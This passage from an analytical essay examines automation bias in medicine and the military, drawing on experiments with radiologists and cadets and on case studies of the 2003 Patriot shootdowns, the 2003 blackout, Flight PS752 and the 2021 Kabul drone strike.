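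Medicine provides a clearer test of expertise. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. To build trust, the first ten suggestions were all correct. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

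| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made a large difference, but even the best group got more than half of these images wrong. The experiment used invented suggestions that were wrong more often than a hospital would probably tolerate, so the table measures how people respond to bad advice, not how often it would harm patients.

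*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* found much less harm in another radiography experiment. Participants made a diagnosis, saw the AI's assessment and could then change their minds. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong (9.6 among students). Making a diagnosis first may have made them more likely to stick to it. But the two experiments used different images and tasks, so comparing them cannot prove that diagnosing first mattered.

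Warnings help somewhat. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes an experiment in which people classified images of dark and light cells, and a simulated AI gave wrong advice on one type of image. Unaided participants misclassified 4% of those images, while participants with the AI misclassified 32% to 35%. In a later phase, the error rate was 15% among people who had been warned that the AI made mistakes, 24% among those who had not, and 6% among those who had worked without the AI. Nearly everyone could do the task alone, so the wrong advice replaced judgements that people could have made correctly themselves.

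### Friend or enemy

Few of these experiments involved military decisions. One that did, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

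Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew a little about AI to rely on it most, because beginners often overestimate their understanding. They scored each person's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it. The predicted chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20% for people with the lowest scores, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the highest. Confidence in one's own ability also mattered. People who had got every practice aircraft right changed their answers about 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for people who had got none right.

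The curve measures reliance rather than error. The 20%, 25% and 16% include both answers changed for the better, when the advice was right, and answers changed for the worse, when it was wrong. Participants had also identified only 53% of the practice aircraft correctly, barely better than chance, so many had good reason to take advice. Only 25 people answered both quiz questions about AI correctly, so the result at the top of the scale is based on a small group.

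Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, made the stakes more vivid by first showing participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the aftermath of a drone strike. Participants then briefly viewed a series of targets marked as friend or foe and had to decide from memory which ones to attack. An AI gave a second opinion, which was random. According to The Engineer's *Study shows alarming level of trust in AI*, two-thirds of participants let it influence them, although the researchers had told them that it could be wrong. UC Merced's *Study* reports that about 70% of first choices were correct but only about 50% of final ones. The participants never learned whether they had chosen correctly, so they could not discover that the advice was worthless. Commanders who rarely get reliable reports on whom a strike killed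 have the same difficulty.

The most direct military evidence comes from Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*. In May 2025 they gave the aircraft test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. The main analysis covered the easier rounds with AI advice, where people could find the right answer by looking carefully. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of these rounds and civilians in 9.0%. In rounds where the advice was wrong, the predicted rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians.

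The real gap between cadets and civilians may be wider. The analysis covers 516 rounds for the cadets, about the number of easy rounds in which they received any AI advice, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. If so, wrong advice could do harm only when the first answer was right. Practice scores suggest that first answers were right about 77% of the time for cadets and 52% for civilians. On that assumption, wrong advice overturned about 11% of the cadets' correct answers and 35% of the civilians'.

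The experiment cannot show whether military education explains the difference, because the cadets were volunteers, were much better at the task, and took the test three years after the civilians, when AI was more familiar. A gap remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and knowledge of AI. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for an extensively tested adviser as for one still in training, while civilians in the comparison group hardly distinguished between the two.

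Kahn and colleagues could test only errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice. Cadets could not revise their answers when no advice arrived, so the experiment does not show whether they would notice something that an AI had failed to mention. All the participants in the aircraft and drone experiments also gave their own answer before they heard the machine's, which an analyst who starts from a ranked list of targets does not do.

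### Good advice ignored

People also reject advice they should take. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of the rounds and civilians in 45.1%, far more often than either group followed wrong advice. These figures are probably too high, because participants who answered correctly and kept their answer after the AI agreed would apparently count as rejecting good advice.

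The larger survey gives better evidence. The advice was random, so it must have contradicted participants' first answers about half the time. They changed their answers in 23% of rounds, so they kept their first answers in more than half of the disagreements, even though most of them did little better than chance at the task.

Kahn and colleagues cite the Vincennes as an example of a crew rejecting a machine that was correct. That fits the petty officer who still believed the aircraft was an F-14 after his second query, but not the adviser who never looked at the altitude. Distrust and inattention can lead to the same disaster, but trusting the computer more would have helped only someone who was reading it.

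Frequent false alarms are a common reason people ignore a machine. Suppose that one in 1,000 radar contacts is hostile, and that an alarm sounds for 99% of hostile contacts and 1% of harmless ones. Among 100,000 contacts, it will sound correctly 99 times and falsely 999 times. Most of its warnings are false because attacks are rare, even though few designers would call an alarm with a 1% error rate unreliable. A crew that has learned to disregard the alarm will be right about ten times out of eleven, but will also ignore nearly every real attack.

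Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. Improving the software reduces the number of errors that reach the reviewer, but the reviewer may also catch a smaller share of them.

Following such an aid can still be sensible. If it is right 94% of the time and a person working alone is right 80% of the time, the person does better by always following it than by ignoring it. Whether to check depends on how likely the advice is to be wrong, how likely a check is to reveal the error, and how much harm would be avoided compared with the effort of checking. If 6% of recommendations are wrong and a check reveals half of those, checking is worthwhile when the harm from an error is more than about 33 times the effort of a check. A missed button press in a simulator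 may not do that much harm, but an attack on the wrong building almost always does, so following the aid without checking can be reasonable in routine work and indefensible in targeting.

### What one reviewer adds

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that compared people and AI working together with each working alone. On average, the combination scored 0.23 standard deviations below whichever of the two was better alone, although organisations often assume it will do better than both. This can happen even when the AI helps people. If a person is right 80% of the time, a machine 90% and the two together 87%, the person is more accurate with the machine's help, but the machine alone is more accurate still.

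Combinations of people and AI did worse on tasks that involved making decisions and better on those that involved creating something. They also did better where people working alone outperformed the AI, according to MIT Sloan. This is probably because a reviewer can improve on a machine only by knowing when to overrule it, which is hard for someone who is worse at the task than the machine.

Suppose that software makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 are wrong. A reviewer rejects 30 of the wrong ones but also 5% of the 950 good ones, or about 48, and so adds more errors than they remove. In targeting, the review may still be worthwhile, since rejecting a good target usually does less harm than striking a school or a shop. But the example shows why the number of rejected recommendations does not measure how well a reviewer is doing.

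*Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* describes a test of military software that marked possible undersea threats. Participants relied on it to a reasonable degree, but when alert they detected and classified targets no better with it than without it. With the software, their detection did not get worse as they tired, but they became more confident in their false alarms. A tired reviewer's confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether someone else should check the result.

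The calculation in the first section assumed each reviewer catches 80% of the errors a reader could see. The students in Skitka's first experiment caught 59% of the events the aid missed and resisted only 35% of its wrong instructions. If three reviewers each caught 35% and their misses were independent, nearly three in ten wrong records would get past all of them. The experiment with pairs gives little reason to expect independence. The cadets did far better: they kept perhaps 89% of their correct answers when given wrong advice. They were good at the task and had already made up their minds, and the picture contained the evidence they needed.

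A single human check can therefore stop many errors when the reviewer can do the task unaided, judges the case before seeing the machine's answer, and has separate evidence and time to consult it. Few of the reviewers in the Belgrade case had any of these advantages. Skitka's students needed only to glance at a gauge to check the machine, but a target reviewer whose databases are all out of date has no reliable source to check against.

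Errors of omission are even harder to catch, because the reviewer has nothing to reject. Somebody has to search the area independently to notice a protected site that the software did not list. This repeats part of the machine's work and uses up some of the time it saved.

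## Patriot misclassifications and the North American blackout, 2003

In 2003, trained operators made both of the errors that participants had made in Skitka's simulated cockpit. During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries mistook two friendly aircraft for missiles and shot them down, killing three people. In August, operators at an Ohio electricity company received no alarms and assumed their grid was working normally, while faults on it grew into a blackout that affected about 50 million people.

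### A Tornado that met the criteria

At 2:48 a.m. on 23 March, a British Tornado returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait had just begun to descend when a Patriot missile hit it, killing the pilot and navigator. According to the Ministry of Defence's summary of the RAF inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the battery's crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their radar indicated an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals, flying straight at them. A transponder query brought no reply. The crew fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

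The Patriot's computer recognised hostile missiles by their flight path and other features, including the lack of a transponder reply. Its criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and a jet descending towards its base could meet them. The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. The software seems to have applied them correctly, so a crew who checked their computer for faults would probably have found none.

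The Tornado's transponder should have prevented the mistake. Ground crew had successfully tested its encrypted mode before the engines started, but the inquiry found no firm evidence that it responded to any query during the mission. The most likely explanation was a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. There were procedures for flying home with a failed transponder, but the crew could not follow them because they did not know theirs had failed.

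The battery also lacked the codes for a simpler, unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry counted this as a contributory factor, although a transponder without power might not have answered in that mode either. The missing reply was also weaker evidence than it may have seemed. The computer had labelled the aircraft a missile partly because there was no reply, so the missing reply could not independently confirm the label.

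Other units might have supplied an independent check, but the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. The inquiry thought a better picture would probably have helped them recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not focused on teaching them to recognise false alarms. This training made sense against real missiles, when waiting would be dangerous, but it was poorly suited to a sky full of friendly aircraft.

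US Central Command's investigation found no negligence, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame.

### An order to get ready

After the Tornado's loss, Patriot units put their launchers on standby. Their computers could stay in automatic mode, but the launchers could not fire until someone returned them to ready. Commanders apparently wanted a second look at each target before the system engaged it.

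*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how this safeguard failed on 2 April. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s and later studied the shootdowns for the Army. Electromagnetic interference created a false track, which the system reported as a ballistic missile. The battalion officer directing the battle ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only that the batteries should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired.

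The interceptor was a new type that uses its own seeker as it nears the target. There was no ballistic missile for it to find, and it hit a US Navy F/A-18 instead. CBS News reported that the aircraft was on a bombing run near Karbala and that its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed. The military released its findings more than 20 months later, according to *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004).

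An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for failing to abort the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this unfair because the board was judging with hindsight and the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. The standby rule had also made the word "ready" dangerous. It would normally leave time for another decision, but in automatic mode it removed the last barrier to firing.

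### What the software did and what people told it to do

Blaming "the automation" for both shootdowns hides several human decisions that came earlier.

| Aircraft | What the software did | What people had already decided |
|---|---|---|
| Tornado | Labelled a descending jet as an anti-radiation missile | To use criteria for missiles from all over the world, and to train crews to fire early and trust the label |
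| F/A-18 | Reported interference as a ballistic missile, then fired when a launcher became ready | To keep batteries in automatic mode, with standby as the main restraint |

A Patriot in semi-automatic mode fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley learned from one of the contractor's engineers that the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Nearly anything Safeguard detected there during a nuclear war would have been a threat. Patriot worked lower, among friendly aircraft, where it was much more likely to misidentify what it detected.

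The Army originally advised against using the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to control each step of an interception. Hawley argues that the war left the Army overconfident in the system. His 1992 paper warned about the risks of automation in air defence, but the Army then assigned less experienced crews and cut their training. He has an interest in showing that he was right, but other evidence supports him. UPI (2003) describes an earlier exercise in which jamming disabled the transponder and radio signals. When friendly fighters strayed into the Patriots' zones, the batteries "fired on" them 50% of the time. The figure fell to 6% when the transponders were working again.

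Friendly aircraft therefore depended mainly on transponders for protection, and the transponders were unreliable. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, found that their encrypted mode had performed very poorly in Iraq and badly in many training exercises. The board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

The board still judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and probably stopped every one. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period, and two ended in a Patriot shootdown, or about one in 20,000. However, the batteries engaged just 11 targets, including the two aircraft, so nearly one engagement in five destroyed a friendly aircraft. For a crew deciding whether to believe a missile warning, the rate per engagement matters more than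 the rate per sortie.

The board recommended giving operators more control. The Air Force had already gone further during the war by barring the batteries from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile could have landed before permission arrived, but no more ballistic missiles came after the restriction.

The Army later added incidents like those of 2003 to its training and taught crews to question the computer's labels. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was not much longer and that similar mistakes still occurred in tests of new software. Other air defence systems have the same problem. Fabey's *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea in December 2024 and that both crew members ejected safely.

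### The afternoon the alarms stopped

The blackout of 14 August 2003 developed much more slowly. FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, ran the grid around Cleveland and Akron. The Midwest ISO, a regional coordinator, was supposed to warn it of approaching trouble. The coordinator used a computer model called a state estimator to combine measurements from across the grid into one consistent picture. A second program used this picture to predict what would happen if another line or generator failed.

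The times below come from the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004).

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:15 | The coordinator's model gives an unusable result because nobody has told it that a line is out of service |
| 13:07 | An analyst has corrected the model, but forgets to switch its automatic updates back on and goes to lunch |
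| 13:31 | A large generator on Lake Erie shuts down |
| 14:14 | FirstEnergy's control room receives its last valid alarm |
| 14:41–14:54 | FirstEnergy's main alarm server fails, followed by its backup |
| 15:05 | A first major transmission line touches a tree and disconnects |
| 15:32 | A second line does the same |
| 15:41 | A third follows; the coordinator's model starts giving usable results again |
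| 15:42 | A FirstEnergy operator tells the computer staff that nothing is updating |
| 16:05:57 | The Sammis–Star line disconnects and the uncontrollable cascade begins |
| 16:13 | More than 508 generating units have shut down |

The coordinator's model was effectively out of use for nearly four hours. When staff restarted it at about 14:40, it failed again. Another line had gone down in southern Ohio, but the model still treated it as working, so its calculations did not match the measurements. The loss of that line had no significant electrical effect on FirstEnergy's grid. An operator mistakenly confirmed that the line was in service, and an engineer spent about 20 minutes trying to make the model work on that assumption before a telephone call to a neighbouring coordinator established that the line was down.

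### A silent failure and its backup

FirstEnergy's alarms failed because of a programming error. The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004) explains that two processes gained write access to the same data at the same moment. This corrupted the data and sent the alarm program into an endless loop. The processes could collide only within a window of milliseconds, and engineers at GE Energy, which supplied the system, took about eight weeks to find the fault.

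New data piled up behind the stalled program until its server failed. The system then moved the program, still stalled, to a backup server, which failed 13 minutes later. A backup server can take over when a machine breaks, but this fault moved with the software.

Both failures triggered automatic messages to FirstEnergy's computer staff, who restarted the main server by 15:08. Their diagnostics showed every expected process running, so they believed they had fixed the problem. They did not know the alarms were frozen and did not ask the operators about them.

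The system also had no way to warn operators that its alarms had stopped. It kept collecting accurate data and sending them to neighbouring companies. The operators could have searched their own screens for changes, but they did not know they needed to. Some paper charts kept scrolling with their pens stuck at the last valid reading, and investigators found no sign that anyone noticed.

GE Energy told The Register that its customers had run the system for more than three million hours without triggering this fault, and doubted that more testing would have found it. At the 95% confidence level, that record is still compatible with up to one failure per million hours. More than 100 utilities used the system. If each ran one copy around the clock, they would accumulate about 880,000 hours a year, so that rate could have meant nearly one failure a year among them.

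FirstEnergy's alarms had also failed before, from other causes, so the operators had reason to distrust a long silence. Suppose that alarms normally arrive at random, averaging six an hour. Half an hour without one would then happen only about 5% of the time, and a full hour about 0.25%. A quiet hour on a busy afternoon would be a strong sign that something was broken, but an operator would need to know the usual rate and keep count to recognize it.

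A regular signal, like the messages NORAD used to check its lines, can reveal a silent failure without anyone having to keep count. But the signal must be impossible to mistake for an alarm. NORAD's was mistaken for one in 1980.

### The calls that operators discounted

Several people outside FirstEnergy's control room had better information than its operators. At 14:32 the neighbouring utility AEP called to say that a line the two companies shared had briefly disconnected. FirstEnergy's operators had seen no sign of this and did not pursue it. AEP called again at 15:19 with confirmation from its own equipment. The operator replied that FirstEnergy had received no alarms and therefore saw no problem. A minute later, AEP's own staff decided to treat some of their readings as a "fluke". Like the captain of the USS Sides, they had correct information but deferred to people who seemed likely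 to know more.

The calls became more urgent after 15:35. A nuclear plant on Lake Erie reported voltage spikes three times in ten minutes and warned that it might soon have to shut down. The coordinator called about a possible overload. By then the operators suspected trouble, but thought it was on somebody else's system. They seldom told one another what they had heard, and the control room had no wall map to show how the reports fitted together.

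A tree-trimming crew saw a line touch a tree but named the wrong line when reporting it. The operator checked that line, saw power flowing through it and became more confused. The wrong name made the crew's correct observation harder to use than a vague report of trouble in the area would have been.

At 15:56 a second regional coordinator, PJM, warned that the Sammis–Star line was carrying more than its emergency limit. FirstEnergy could not confirm this. Its emergency limit for the line was 1,310 megavolt-amperes, a measure of electrical load, while PJM, the Midwest ISO and AEP used 1,076. The same flow could therefore exceed their limit but not FirstEnergy's. Investigators could not establish when FirstEnergy's figure had changed or why the company had not told everyone concerned.

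### The fast minutes

The first three major lines were carrying no more than their emergency limits when they touched overgrown trees and failed. Each failure pushed more power onto the remaining lines, and smaller ones began to sag and fail too.

Sammis–Star failed for a different reason. Relays protect a line by disconnecting it when they detect high current and low voltage, a combination that usually indicates a short circuit. At 16:05:57 an overload produced the same readings, and the relays disconnected Sammis–Star although it had no short circuit. Relays on other lines responded to overloads in the same way, which made the cascade faster and wider. By 16:13 the failures had spread from Ohio to Ontario and New York.

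The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force concluded that operators could have prevented this by deliberately cutting off some customers. According to its modelling, removing 500 to 1,000 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before 15:41 would have kept Sammis–Star in service. After that, the necessary cut grew to 1,500 megawatts, more than a fifth of the area's peak demand that year. The investigators were not entirely consistent about the deadline, warning in one place that 15:46 might already have been too late and saying in another that the cut would have worked at any time before Sammis–Star failed.

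The blackout eventually cut off about 61,800 megawatts of demand, roughly 41 times as much as the largest of these cuts. The choice was harder at the time than it looks in hindsight, because an operator would have had to black out part of a major city on the basis of some puzzling telephone calls, with no alarms to justify it. Besides information, the operators probably needed confidence that the emergency was real and that it was theirs to deal with.

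### When a person could still have intervened

When a symbol on their screen indicated that a missile was in a certain place and coming their way, the Patriot crews could wait, query it or ask another unit. FirstEnergy's operators had no comparable indication to question, so to discover the problem they first had to ask whether their alarms were working.

In both cases, equipment failed without alerting anyone, and people misread its silence. The Patriot crew took the lack of a reply from the Tornado's transponder as a sign of an enemy, while the grid operators took the lack of alarms as a sign of safety. After the Tornado's loss, the RAF's reviewing commander recommended testing every aircraft's transponder after take-off and making the cockpit warning respond to every type of failure. Both measures would reveal a failure to someone who could act on it.

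The operators had very different amounts of time to act. The crew that fired on the Tornado had about a minute. In the F/A-18 case, once a launcher was ready, the officer could no longer prevent the launch and had only a brief opportunity to abort the missile in flight. FirstEnergy's operators had an hour and 51 minutes between their last valid alarm and the loss of Sammis–Star, but for most of that time they did not know they had a decision to make. Once the cascade began, no human action could have stopped it.

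Earlier still, there was time to fix both problems without hurrying. The Army could have narrowed the Patriot's criteria for identifying missiles before the war, and FirstEnergy could have cut back its trees in any of the preceding summers. The company's tree-trimming crew was already working three spans away when one of the lines failed at 15:32.

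## The shooting down of Flight PS752 and the Kabul drone strike, 2020–2021

On 8 January 2020 an Iranian air defence operator watched Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 on his radar for about 43 seconds before he fired at it. All 176 people on board died. On 29 August 2021 American analysts followed a white car around Kabul for about eight hours before a drone destroyed it, killing ten civilians, seven of them children. The analysts had far more time to discover their mistake than the operator did, which suggests that lack of time is not the main reason early errors survive.

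### A launcher that had lost north

Five days before the flight, an American drone killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani near Baghdad. At about 2 a.m. on 8 January, Iran fired some 22 ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq that housed American troops, and its commanders expected retaliation. The Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a force separate from Iran's regular army, placed mobile missile launchers around Tehran. One of them, a Russian-made Tor-M1, stood west of the capital near the flight paths of Imam Khomeini airport.

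The Civil Aviation Organization of Iran's *PS752 Accident Investigation* (2020) begins its explanation with an alignment error. The crew moved the missile launcher and failed to realign its direction system with north, so every object on the operator's screen appeared 107 degrees clockwise from its true position. Iran's final report, published in March 2021, puts the error at 105 degrees.

Operators measure a bearing clockwise from north, so east is 90 degrees and south is 180. The airliner was at a bearing of 143 degrees from the launcher. Adding 107 degrees gives 250, the bearing the operator saw.

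| | True value | Value on the operator's screen |
|---|---|---|
| Bearing from the launcher | 143° (southeast) | 250° (west-southwest) |
| Course of the aircraft | 309° (northwest) | 52° (northeast) |
| Distance, speed and height | – | Unaffected by the misalignment |

The same addition turns a course of 309 degrees into 56, not 52. The small difference may mean the two measurements were taken a few seconds apart. An aircraft 10 kilometres away would have appeared about 16 kilometres from its true position.

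The airliner really was approaching the launcher, on a course only 14 degrees off the 323 degrees that would have taken it directly overhead. The misalignment rotated the whole picture, which left this relationship unchanged but changed where the aircraft seemed to come from. A flight climbing out of Tehran's airport now looked like something flying towards Tehran from the direction of Iraq, on a night when the air defence network had already warned its units several times about incoming cruise missiles.

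### Forty-three seconds

The operator detected the aircraft at 6:13:56 a.m. He tried to report it to a coordination centre 23 seconds later, but the message did not get through. After another 20 seconds without an answer, he fired. The missile exploded near the airliner 17 seconds after launch. His radar was still tracking the target, so he fired again, 30 seconds after the first shot.

The Civil Aviation Organization of Iran describes four links in the chain: the misalignment, the lost message, the decision that the target was a threat, and the launch without a command. It argues that the airliner would have been safe if any one of them had not happened. The launch broke the rules, which gave an operator no authority to fire if he could not reach the centre. But the operator could launch without anyone else's consent, so the rule protected the airliner only if a man who thought Tehran was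 under attack obeyed it.

The lost message mattered because the centre had separate information, having cleared the Ukrainian flight itself. Janes, a defence publisher, points out that the centre might have realised the launcher was misaligned if the message had arrived.

The four links were also partly connected. Iran's investigators acknowledge that the misalignment made the misidentification much more likely. The high alert made the operator more ready to shoot, and it may also have caused the message to be lost, which disabled the check that could have stopped a hasty launch. Iranian officials suggested that the network was overloaded, and Canadian investigators thought the most likely reason was the volume of messages that the alert produced.

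### What Iran's account leaves unexplained

The fullest criticism is Global Affairs Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021), written by a government team that also used classified intelligence. The team accepted that the operator probably mistook the airliner for a hostile target and found no evidence that anyone had ordered or planned the attack. But it criticized Iran for blaming one man and a few technical faults while declaring the military's conduct outside the scope of its safety investigation.

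Iran has not explained how the operator used the aircraft's speed and climb, or whether he used them at all. The rotated radar picture should still have shown both correctly, and a climbing airliner does not behave like an incoming cruise missile. Some Tor launchers have a camera that might have shown the airliner's flashing lights in the dark. They can also query a transponder, but the Russian equipment may use a different frequency band from civilian aircraft, so the airliner's working transponder may not have helped. A Tor normally has a crew of three or four, and Iran's report does not mention what the others did.

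Iran says the crew moved the launcher 100 metres at 4:54 a.m., but such a short drive does not usually require realignment. Carrying the launcher on a trailer with its power off could have caused the misalignment, and the unit had arrived at its position around midnight. If the launcher had been misaligned since then, the crew and their commanders would have had about six hours to find the error.

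The crew and their commanders had more chances to notice the error if the radar was on when earlier flights left. Iran says the launcher stayed on standby from the move until 6:07, five minutes before the airliner took off. Four other airliners left the airport in that time. Global Affairs Canada found it hard to believe that a unit on the highest alert would be inactive for over an hour. It concluded that the radar was probably working, that the crew had very likely discussed earlier flights with their commanders, and that the commanders should have noticed these flights appearing in the wrong place.

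Each version has a weakness. Iran's requires an implausibly relaxed crew, but it explains why the operator fired at Flight 752 and not at the four airliners before it, since Flight 752 would have been the first departure he saw. In the Canadian version, he presumably also saw the earlier flights coming from the direction of Iraq, and somebody or something persuaded him not to fire. It is hard to see why nobody then questioned their apparent direction. The launcher's recorders could settle which version is correct, but Iran has not given outsiders access to them.

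Other criticisms concern decisions senior officials made hours earlier. Iran's military had judged the risk of misidentifying a flight from the airport "low", so the airspace over Tehran stayed open and airlines received no official warning. The only precaution that applied to Flight 752 was a rule that the military had to approve each departure. The military approved the flight about 17 minutes before take-off, so somebody there knew a civilian airliner was about to leave, but Iran has never shown whether anyone told the launcher's crew. American regulators had barred their own airlines from Iranian airspace at 3:40 a.m. because of the danger of misidentification, but the notice did not go to the Ukrainian airline.

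After shooting down Flight PS752, Iran's military repeated its risk assessment with the operator's errors included and again concluded that the flight had been safe to depart. This suggests that the military assessed whether its procedures were sound on paper and gave little weight to how crews on high alert would follow them.

FlightGlobal, an aviation news service, notes that the final report did not explore the flight's late departure or the danger to airliners scheduled to leave after it. The crew had waited for staff to unload excess baggage. If Iran's timing is correct, an airliner that left 15 minutes earlier might have passed while the radar was off.

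Iranian officials denied for three days that a missile had hit the aircraft, and bulldozers cleared wreckage before foreign investigators could examine it. An unnamed Ukrainian official quoted in SBS News' *Iran says 'human error' to blame for downing of Ukrainian passenger plane* called the 2020 account "not particularly credible" because Iran had changed its story so often. Canada and Ukraine were seeking reparations, which gave them a reason to stress the responsibility of senior officials. But nearly all the detail about the launcher comes from the state that fired the missiles, so the misalignment is best treated as probable. The Canadian experts thought an error of that size was conceivable and consistent with the other evidence.

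### A white Corolla

The Kabul strike took place in the last days of the American withdrawal from Afghanistan. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and scores of Afghans at a gate of the city's airport. *Military Investigation Reveals How the U.S. Botched a Drone Strike in Kabul* (Khan, 2023) reports that officials had intelligence that another attack on the airport was coming and would involve a white Toyota Corolla. Analysts then saw a white Corolla stop at what they believed was an Islamic State compound.

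The driver was Zamarai Ahmadi, a 43-year-old who worked for an American food charity. The tip may have been correct about a different car. If so, the mistake resembled the one on the Vincennes, where an operator correctly read a genuine military code but attributed it to the wrong aircraft.

Drones followed Ahmadi for about eight hours. Truthout reports that the observers mistook the water containers he was carrying for explosives. Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, says they also took the way he drove as a sign that he was a militant. A Reaper drone then fired a Hellfire missile at the car outside his home. The dead included three of his children, aged 10 to 20, and two three-year-old girls, according to the Center for Civilians in Conflict.

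Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the Kabul strike. His team interviewed 29 people and examined the same data that the strike team had used. Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike that killed* (2021) quotes his conclusion that the causes were "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns". He found no violation of law and no criminal negligence. Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021) quotes him describing the disconnects as "an aggregate process breakdown, in which many people are involved".

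The military released only a one-page summary of Said's findings and classified the rest, so outsiders cannot tell who failed to pass on what. Human Rights Watch (2021) called the summary opaque and argued that press investigations offered compelling evidence that the strike team had not taken every feasible precaution. Further evidence came from 66 redacted pages of a separate US Central Command investigation, which The New York Times obtained through a lawsuit. JURIST's *New York Times releases redacted US military report on failed Afghanistan drone* (2023) says the military never completed that investigation.

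### How watching longer can make an error worse

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and to interpret unclear evidence in its favour. It differs a little from the "scenario fulfillment" that investigators suspected on the Vincennes, where a crew member reported a descent that was not happening. The observers in Kabul correctly saw Ahmadi carry containers and drive around the city, but misjudged what these acts meant.

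A calculation shows why eight hours of surveillance can be worse than one. Suppose a city has 5,000 white Corollas and one belongs to the attackers. The odds that any particular white Corolla is the right one are 1 to 4,999. Analysts then see a white Corolla stop at a suspicious address, which the attackers' car is 100 times as likely to do as any other. The odds that this is the attackers' car rise to 100 to 4,999, a probability of about 2%.

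They then watch the car for eight hours and see one ordinary act each hour, such as loading a container or picking up a passenger. An innocent driver is as likely to do these things as an attacker, so the probability should stay at 2% however long they watch. But suppose they treat each act as twice as likely if the driver is an attacker. Nobody would notice this modest exaggeration in a single judgement, but repeating it every hour has a large effect on the probability.

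| Hours of watching | Justified probability | Probability if each act counts double |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | 2% | 7% |
| 4 | 2% | 24% |
| 6 | 2% | 56% |
| 8 | 2% | 84% |

In this example, the error grows over time. The analysts would also feel they had been thorough, because they could point to eight separate observations.

Watching for longer helps only if innocent drivers and attackers would behave differently on camera, or if somebody looks for information elsewhere. Learning who employed the driver would have helped more than several more hours of video, if anyone could have done it in time. Analysts can also write down at the start what they would expect to see if the driver were innocent. If the list includes loading containers and making several stops, those acts cannot later count against the driver.

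### The last two minutes

CBS News reports that the video showed a child in the compound two minutes before the launch. Said was certain that nobody on the strike team had noticed. His reviewers already knew that children had died there, and they could replay the recording. Still, two minutes is nearly three times as long as the Iranian operator had in total, and noticing even one child might have been enough to stop the launch.

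The military was much quicker to recognise the harm than to doubt the target. According to Common Dreams, the released documents show that analysts reported possible civilian deaths within minutes and concluded within three hours that at least three children had died. Airwars describes a similar sequence in a strike of May 2017, during the campaign against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria. A vehicle's speed prompted that attack, and officials reviewing the footage afterwards quickly identified the two people killed as children. People may have been easier to see after the missiles hit, but reviewers were also trying to find out whom the strike had killed, while observers beforehand had been trying to find out whether the vehicle was the threat they were looking for.

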